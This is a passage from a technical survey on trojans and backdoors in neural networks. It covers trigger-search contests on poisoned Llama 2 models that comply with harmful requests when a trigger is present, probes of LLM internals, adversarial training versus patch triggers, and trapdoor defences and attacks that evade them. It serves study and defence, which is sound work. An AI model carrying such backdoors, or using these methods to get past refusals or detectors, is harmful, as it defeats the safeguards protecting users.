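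One observation suggests that the tampering did matter. The team's search for a string that produced one target was much faster when it started from the known trigger of an unrelated target, sometimes taking only one to three steps. Implanting 1,000 trojans may have created a region in which a small change to the input switches the model from one target to another. The team could not explain the effect, and the evidence would be more convincing with a test of the same starting points on the original model.

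Straznickas and colleagues also propose a measure of how "tightly" an attacker has inserted a trojan. They start a search at the real trigger and check whether changing any single token makes the target more likely. If none does, the trigger is a local optimum. Only 5.5% of the real triggers were local optima in the model for the contest's practice phase, compared with about 33% in the model for the final phase, which the organisers had apparently trained harder against searches. For the other two-thirds of the final-phase triggers, changing a single token made the target more likely, so a search that follows the target's probability will tend to move away from the real trigger even if it starts there.

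Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the gap between REASR and Recall to the very large number of possible strings, and suggests that the gap grows with model size. The number of strings can't be the whole explanation, because a gap arises only if many strings other than the real triggers also work. If only the real triggers worked, a larger search space would make it harder to find any working string, and both scores would be low.

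The suggestion about model size is hard to test with these scores. REASR cannot exceed 1 and random guesses give a Recall of about 0.14, so the gap between the two can hardly exceed 0.86, and it was already 0.82 on the smaller model. Counting the different strings that work, or measuring how long a search takes to find one, would leave more room to show a difference between models.

### The SaTML 2024 contest

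*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used universal triggers. The organisers trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on human preferences to refuse harmful requests. They also poisoned 25% of the preference data, so that each copy learned to comply with any harmful request that ended in its own trigger. Entrants had to find one string for each copy.

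A separate "reward model" r judged the answers, giving high values to safe ones. For the question q, let Aⱼ(q + sⱼ) be the answer of model j when the entrant's string sⱼ follows the question. The entrant's score was

score = Σ over the five models j of [ average over questions q of r(q, Aⱼ(q + sⱼ)) ]

The lowest score won, whether or not the string resembled the implanted trigger. To exclude shortcuts, the rules barred strings that were themselves instructions and strings that made the model give the same harmful answer every time.

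Twelve teams entered. The table gives the average reward on 2,300 questions that they had not seen.

| Model | No string | Implanted trigger | First-placed team | Second-placed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |
| **Total** | **12.0** | **−37.7** | **−33.4** | **−29.7** |

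The winning team's strings had 91% of the implanted triggers' total effect. They fell short because of the first model; on the other four combined, they did slightly better than the implanted triggers (−26.4 against −25.7).

Some of the strings were close to the real triggers. The second-placed team found the fourth model's trigger exactly and all but the last character of the fifth model's. Both teams submitted strings for the second model that contained part of its trigger. But the winners' strings for the first and fourth models shared no tokens with the real triggers. Their string for the first model had about two-thirds of the real trigger's effect, and their string for the fourth had a stronger effect than the real trigger.

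Rando and colleagues conclude that implanted triggers are a strong upper bound on a model's bad behaviour, but the fourth model shows that the bound is not strict. A safer conclusion is that twelve teams working to a deadline found the triggers hard to beat.

The unrelated strings may not have activated the trojans at all. GCG, the method behind many of the entries in both contests, was designed to find universal strings that make clean models comply with harmful requests. The winners found their strings for the first and fourth models similarly, by searching for text that made a common refusal less likely. Testing those strings on a copy of Llama 2 trained on the same preferences without the poison would have shown how much of their effect came from the poisoning.

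The organisers tested five random strings for each model on a separate set of questions. On average, the strings had between 2% and 30% of the implanted trigger's effect, depending on the model. These figures are not false activation rates, because an average reward can't distinguish a few very harmful answers from many slightly worse ones. Meaningless text at the end of a question might also lower the reward on a clean model.

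The two best teams recovered triggers mainly from traces in the weights. The five models had a common origin, so the teams could compare each token's embedding across them and look for tokens that had changed unusually in one model. Rando and colleagues point out that defenders rarely have such a set of related models. Entrants in the 2023 contest could compare their model with the original and still recovered nothing. Their model contained 1,000 triggers, and the organisers had trained it to resist searches, whereas each SaTML model had one short trigger that appeared in a quarter of its preference data. The contests differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

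### Rare words and common phrases

An attacker choosing a text trigger has to weigh the risk that someone notices it against the risk that someone activates it by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes experience with random words and common phrases as triggers. Random words were more specific but more likely to attract attention. Common phrases blended in, but people also used them without intending to activate the trojan.

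They do not give rates for this observation, but it fits the finding in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* that longer combinations of words cause fewer false activations. The earlier *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) reports specificity alongside attack success and tests triggers that require two words to appear together. It also examines "negative training", which uses counterexamples to teach the model that one of the words alone should not activate the trojan.

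Accidental activation can help an attacker who cannot insert anything into a user's request, since that attacker may be counting on the user to type the trigger. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the trojan worked far more often with an ordinary string than with a rare one.

Language models can also reveal a trigger in a way that image classifiers cannot. In one TrojAI round, the trojans were easy to detect because the models had learned to predict the trigger as well as the response to it. When a prompt contained the first word of a three-word trigger, the model supplied the other two, because that sequence had appeared so often during the tampering.

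The programme's next trojans changed a model's behaviour instead of producing a fixed response. One model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a related fictional product, often in words that did not appear in its training data. A score like REASR would not work for such a trojan, since there is no single target string to compare the output with. An evaluator has to judge whether each answer contains an advertisement.

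### Real and partial triggers inside the model

Reese and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity shows when a trojan is active. They used 40 language models trained for a 2024 competition round, including some that had not met its entry requirements. For each trojan, they recorded the model's activity at the last token of many prompts, after every layer. They then built a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores a new prompt by

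score = h · (μ₁ − μ₀)

where h is the activity for that prompt, μ₁ is the average over prompts that activated the trojan and μ₀ the average over prompts that did not. In one version of the experiment, the prompts without the trigger ended at a random point. In the other, they ended with the last word of the trigger, so that the probe could not succeed merely by recognising that word.

The probe's ROC-AUC at the best layer for each trojan had a median of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935 in both versions. At the model's input, however, a probe did quite well against ordinary prompts but no better than guessing against partial triggers. It improved over the next few layers and levelled off after the fourth. The model therefore needs several layers to combine the trigger's words into a signal that differs from the one for its last word.

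The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to write the target immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the target could appear anywhere later in the text. The overall mean implies that the two cases were about equally common, so the median falls at the lower end of the better group and doesn't show this difference. These results are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test data to pick the best layer.

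A probe of this kind can't find an unknown trojan, because building it requires examples with the real trigger. The experiment also doesn't measure false activation. The researchers counted a trojan as active only if the full trigger was present, so they would have put a partial trigger that produced the target in the inactive group. Using the trigger's last word alone as the wrong pattern is also a fairly easy test, and a trigger with one word missing or replaced would be harder.

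Another of their experiments shows why wrong patterns are useful as controls. The researchers looked for a feature linked to the trojan in a question-answering model, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In several layers, texts with and without the trigger had fewer active features in common than they did in a clean model. The same thing happened when the researchers compared harmless texts, including some with an unrelated word about as common as the trigger, so they concluded that they had no evidence of a trojan feature.

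A third experiment used one clean and two trojaned versions of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Each trojaned version had a different single-word trigger. The researchers measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier word when it processes the next one. Each trigger word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two, but the experiment used only five prompts for each word.

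Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural vulnerabilities in language models, and their experiments in that chapter used implanted triggers. Their report has no language-model equivalent of the patch comparison on traffic-sign models. Such a comparison could show how often strings found in clean language models are as reliable as implanted triggers.

In January 2026, they concluded overall that large language models represent a "security crisis". They argue that the number of possible inputs, and triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, make traditional detection obsolete and require too much computation. Their competition results were better than this suggests. They describe trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew, and four detectors had perfect scores in the 2024 round. But *Rethinking Backdoor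 Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors' success depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the model on poisoned data. The programme's evaluations also left out models with more than about 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models and agents, so the warning about today's largest systems is a forecast based on smaller ones.

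## Adversarial robustness and vulnerability to trojans

A model that resists adversarial inputs does not necessarily resist trojans. Its resistance to a trojan depends largely on whether the trigger falls within the range of changes the model has learned to withstand. Small patch triggers usually fall outside that range, and in some experiments training for robustness made them easier to implant.

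### What robust training covers

Adversarial training makes a model practise on the worst nearby version of each training image. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write the trainer's problem as

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′; θ), yᵢ) ]

The set B(xᵢ) contains the allowed versions of the image xᵢ. It is usually a norm ball, often one that limits the change in each colour value to 8/255. The inner search finds the version x′ with the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the model f still gives the correct label yᵢ.

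A 3 × 3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image changes only 27 of the 3,072 values, but it can change each of them by up to 1.0. Its Euclidean length can reach about 5.2, compared with at most 1.74 for a change within the 8/255 limit. Even a patch that changes each value by 0.5 has a length of 2.6. Training within this limit never produces anything like the patch, so it doesn't directly train the model to ignore one.

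By contrast, a universal perturbation kept within 8/255 is in B. Suppose an attacker adds one to a picture of a dog and labels the result "frog". If the original picture is also in the training set, adversarial training pushes the model to classify every image in the ball around it as "dog", including the poisoned copy. The model can't fit both labels, and clean images usually far outnumber poisoned ones. Adversarial training therefore works directly against a faint optimised trigger but not against a patch.

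### Why patches can become easier to implant

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same kind of poisoned data, one network in each pair normally and the other adversarially. The trigger was a small arbitrary patch in the corner of the image, 3 × 3 pixels for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 for ImageNet. They added it only to images of the target class, kept the labels correct, and reported a poisoning rate of 5%. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classified correctly under an adversarial attack.

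| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Digits | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The robust networks' lower clean accuracy does not explain the higher ASR. The robust CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 21% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly across classes, the network would assign only about 2% of images from other classes to the target class without a trigger.

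The effect also appeared when Weng and colleagues doubled the width of the networks or limited the perturbations by Euclidean length. A weaker form of adversarial training, which takes a single step towards the worst case, raised the ASR less, to 83.7% on CIFAR-10 and 18.8% on ImageNet. Even with a one-pixel trigger, the ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

Their explanation is that robust networks rely more on features that small perturbations cannot disturb, and the trigger is such a feature. The patch calculation supports this. During training, the inner search can shift each value of the patch by at most 8/255, which leaves a high-contrast patch almost intact. The same shifts can disrupt many of the subtle features that identify ordinary objects, so the patch becomes one of the most reliable signs of the target class. This should matter most in clean-label poisoning, where a trigger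 is otherwise hard to implant.

The paper's NeurIPS reviewers accepted that the effect was real, but some thought its cause needed more study. One noted that the only evidence for the explanation was a single example image. The meta-reviewer preferred a narrower conclusion, that robust models rely on different features and therefore learn correctly labelled triggers more readily.

Some of the paper's results support the narrower reading, because vulnerability to the trojan and robustness did not rise together. On CIFAR-10, adding layers designed to filter out adversarial noise raised the ASR from 64.1% to 99.6%, while robust accuracy stayed at 0%. On digits, combining those layers with adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 90.6% but an ASR of only 20.8%, close to the ordinary network's 17.2%.

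A reviewer also pointed out that poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 means altering half of the target class, which few attackers could do. But even at a rate of 1%, or a tenth of the class, adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. The ImageNet rate is harder to interpret because each of the 1,000 classes makes up about 0.1% of the training set, so the attacker could not have poisoned 5% of the whole set using only images of the target class.

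### Matching the training to the trigger

In 2022, Gao, Wu and colleagues tested whether a different choice of B would change the result. They added a 3 × 3 checkerboard to 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, kept the correct labels, and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with several kinds of perturbation. When they limited the change to each colour value, the ASR rose as the limit grew to 12/255, in line with the earlier findings. At 16/255 the ASR fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

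Spatial adversarial training lowered the ASR with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. It moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, which can break up the checkerboard. In one comparison, the spatially trained network had a clean accuracy of 84.2% and an ASR of 3.0%. Random spatial distortions that reduced accuracy by about the same amount left the ASR at 45.0%, so searching for the worst distortion made a large difference.

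The same training did little against a picture blended faintly over the whole image, and the ASR stayed at around 80%. Training with a limit on colour values worked much better, reducing the ASR from 98.5% to 4.6% at a limit of 4/255. The blended picture probably exceeded that limit in places, since any opacity above 1.6% can do so. Adversarial training can therefore stop some triggers that exceed its limit, as long as the perturbations used in training disrupt the same kind of pattern.

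The result at 16/255 conflicts with a test by Weng and colleagues, in which the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 100% at that limit. They poisoned ten times as many images, which may explain the difference, although the networks and triggers also differed. A larger limit therefore does not reliably protect against patch triggers.

Because a defender usually doesn't know the trigger, Gao, Wu and colleagues combined spatial changes with small changes to colour values. They tested the combination on seven trojan attacks: four with patches, two with blended patterns and one that warps the image slightly.

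| Data | Training | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined adversarial | 81.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.9% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Combined adversarial | 56.2% | 5.5% | 22.9% |

An ASR of 2.4% on CIFAR-10 is close to what ordinary errors would produce at that accuracy, so the defence removed nearly all of the trojans' effect. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Misclassifying an extra fifth of all normal images may outweigh the benefit of protection against an attack that might never happen.

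They also tried an attack designed with adversarial training in mind. It reached an ASR of up to 48.7% on normally trained networks but at most 2.8% on networks adversarially trained at a limit of 8/255. They suspect that the attacker's optimisation problem was too hard to solve well, so a better search might succeed.

None of these triggers was a universal perturbation optimised on a stand-in model. The results for blended patterns and the conflict between labels described above both suggest that adversarial training would weaken such a trigger. But an optimised trigger can exploit the weaknesses that remain in a robust model, and an attacker can make it stronger than the perturbations allowed in training. The later journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* concludes that training with common perturbations helps only against certain trigger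 patterns.

### What a robustness certificate rules out

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a model will resist an attack, because its search for harmful perturbations may miss the worst one. Certified methods such as interval bound propagation can provide a proof. Interval bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value for all perturbations within a set size limit. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case these bounds allow, no perturbation within the limit can change the model's prediction for that image.

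A certificate of this kind applies to the finished model regardless of how it was trained, so it covers both universal perturbations and trojan triggers that stay within the limit. Weng and colleagues trained a digit classifier with this method on poisoned data and obtained certificates for 84.1% of test images. If the ten classes are the same size, no trigger within the limit can have an ASR above about 18%.

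Their patch was outside the limit, and its ASR on the same classifier was 92.4%, compared with 36.3% on an ordinary network. This does not contradict the certificate, which covers only small changes. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the data poisoned, certified training raised the ASR from 81.8% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%. It certified only 25.8% of the images, so even triggers within the limit could in principle have reached an ASR of about 82%.

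Ruling out trojans more generally would require a different certificate, showing that no small set of altered training examples could have changed the model's answer. Theory suggests that defences will not always be practical. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites proofs that a defence exists when the family of possible models has bounded VC-dimension (a measure of how flexibly the family can label data). For some other families, designing a defence is computationally infeasible.

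### Re-training a model that already has a trojan

Someone who receives a trained model can still re-train it on adversarial inputs. Pang and colleagues tested this on models from their joint attack, which changes the input and the model together. At each step, they generated inputs that fooled the current model and trained it to classify them correctly.

On skin-lesion photographs, ordinary adversarial attacks then succeeded less than 40% of the time, even with the largest perturbation allowed, while the joint attack's original inputs still succeeded nearly 80% of the time. Pang and colleagues describe the joint attack's perturbations as two orders of magnitude smaller, but the maximum sizes they list are 0.03 for ordinary attacks and 0.001 for the joint attack, a factor of 30. The factor was 15 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on the ImageNet subset, and the maximum sizes were equal on traffic signs.

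A maximum change of 0.001 is very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores them in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered photograph would round the perturbation away. The attacker would have to feed unrounded values into the model. The effect that survived re-training was probably the model's altered treatment of the chosen photograph. Testing the unaltered photograph on the re-trained model would help to confirm this.

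Each input in this experiment also had its own perturbation, so the result does not show how re-training affects a trigger shared across inputs. A shared trigger within the perturbation limit might be easier to remove, since adversarial searches often find the trojan's shortcut and re-training would then teach the model to ignore it. Re-training might not remove a patch trojan, because a search restricted to small changes can't reach a high-contrast patch.

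Searching for the trigger directly avoids that restriction and may work better on robust models. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to recover triggers and then trained the networks to ignore them. For a large, complex trigger on CIFAR-10, this reduced the ASR from 99.7% to 39.3% on a normally trained network and from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the ASR fell from 96.3% to 39.8% on the normally trained network and from 49.7% to 4.0% on the adversarially trained one.

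However, the poisoned images had wrong labels in the normally trained networks and correct labels in the robust ones, so the labels, rather than the type of training, may have made the repair easier. The same flaw affects the finding that two methods of screening training data for poisoned examples worked less well with robust networks.

### Robust models and false alarms

According to Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI programme used adversarial training to make its models as resistant to adversarial inputs as was reasonable while keeping them accurate, so that strong responses to a patch would more often indicate a trojan.

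Adversarial training may have led detectors to misjudge some clean models. The researchers compared the training settings of the clean models that detectors often misjudged with those of randomly drawn groups of the same size. In the fourth round, the only setting that stood out was the size of the perturbations used in adversarial training, which tended to be larger for the misjudged models. In the fifth round, the perturbation size, the adversarial training method and the source of the training data all stood out.

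The evidence is suggestive at best. The fourth-round result is based on six misclassified models out of 144 clean ones. The researchers also tested many settings separately, each with a 5% chance of standing out by accident. With ten independent settings, the chance that at least one stands out by accident is 40%. The pattern did not appear in every round, and detectors correctly classified many clean models that had received equally strong adversarial training.

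*Odyssey* (2020) gives some support using a different detector, which looks for a dominant direction in which perturbations change a model's answers. Of three unfamiliar kinds of test, the detector did worst on the adversarially trained models from TrojAI's third round. The paper attributes this partly to having only five images per class, too few to find the right direction, and partly to how adversarial training changes the shape of the decision boundary.

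The easier repairs reported by Weng and colleagues need not contradict these findings, because the researchers repaired only networks they knew were trojaned and did not measure how often the same search would raise a false alarm on a clean robust network. Robust networks respond more to large, recognisable features, so a search might recover an implanted trigger more clearly but also find more convincing natural vulnerabilities. Comparing clean and trojaned networks at several strengths of adversarial training could test this.

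Robustness is a more direct problem for a detector that relies on perturbations changing the model's predictions. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) computes a universal perturbation from 300 clean images and adds it to each suspicious input. The perturbation usually changes the predicted class of a clean image, but an image with a trigger usually stays in the target class because the trigger outweighs the perturbation. The method flags any input whose class does not change, and detected 99.6% to 99.9% of images with triggers on three datasets.

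The method wrongly flags a share of clean images equal to one minus the perturbation's fooling rate. That share is 5% when the fooling rate is 95%, but it would rise to 70% if robust training reduced the fooling rate to 30%. The perturbation used on CIFAR-10 had a Euclidean length of about 3.05, well above the maximum of 1.74 under a limit of 8/255, so a model trained at that limit would not necessarily resist it. The defender would still need to measure the fooling rate on clean images before trusting the result.

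### Trapdoors

A defender can also implant a trojan to catch adversarial attacks. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) calls such a trojan a trapdoor. The defender picks a pattern Δ for each protected class and trains the model to assign any image containing Δ to that class. An attacker searching for a small change that makes the model predict that class should then find the trapdoor's shortcut before finding a natural weakness.

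The defence recognises such attacks by the model's internal features. Let g(x) be the list of features that the network computes for an image x just before its final output. The owner adds Δ to many images and averages their features to obtain a signature S. The detector flags a new input x′ if

cos(g(x′), S) > φ

The cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when their directions are identical. The owner sets the threshold φ according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

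Shan and colleagues tested the trapdoor defence against six adversarial attack methods on digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces. It detected at least 94% of adversarial inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of normal images, and it had little effect on clean accuracy. Without the detector, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, much as they did on models without trapdoors.

The supporting theory assumes that the trapdoor fails on at most a share μ of the owner's images, and that the attacker's images come from a distribution within a distance ρ of the owner's. An adversarial input whose features closely resemble those of a trapdoored image then succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). The theory does not prove that every effective attack follows the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on experiments to show that the usual searches for adversarial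 inputs end up at the trapdoor.

Attackers who know about the defence can look for attacks that avoid the trapdoor. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, and *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) both describe attacks that evaded versions of the detector. A trapdoored model still has its natural weaknesses, so the defence works only as long as attacks use the trapdoor.
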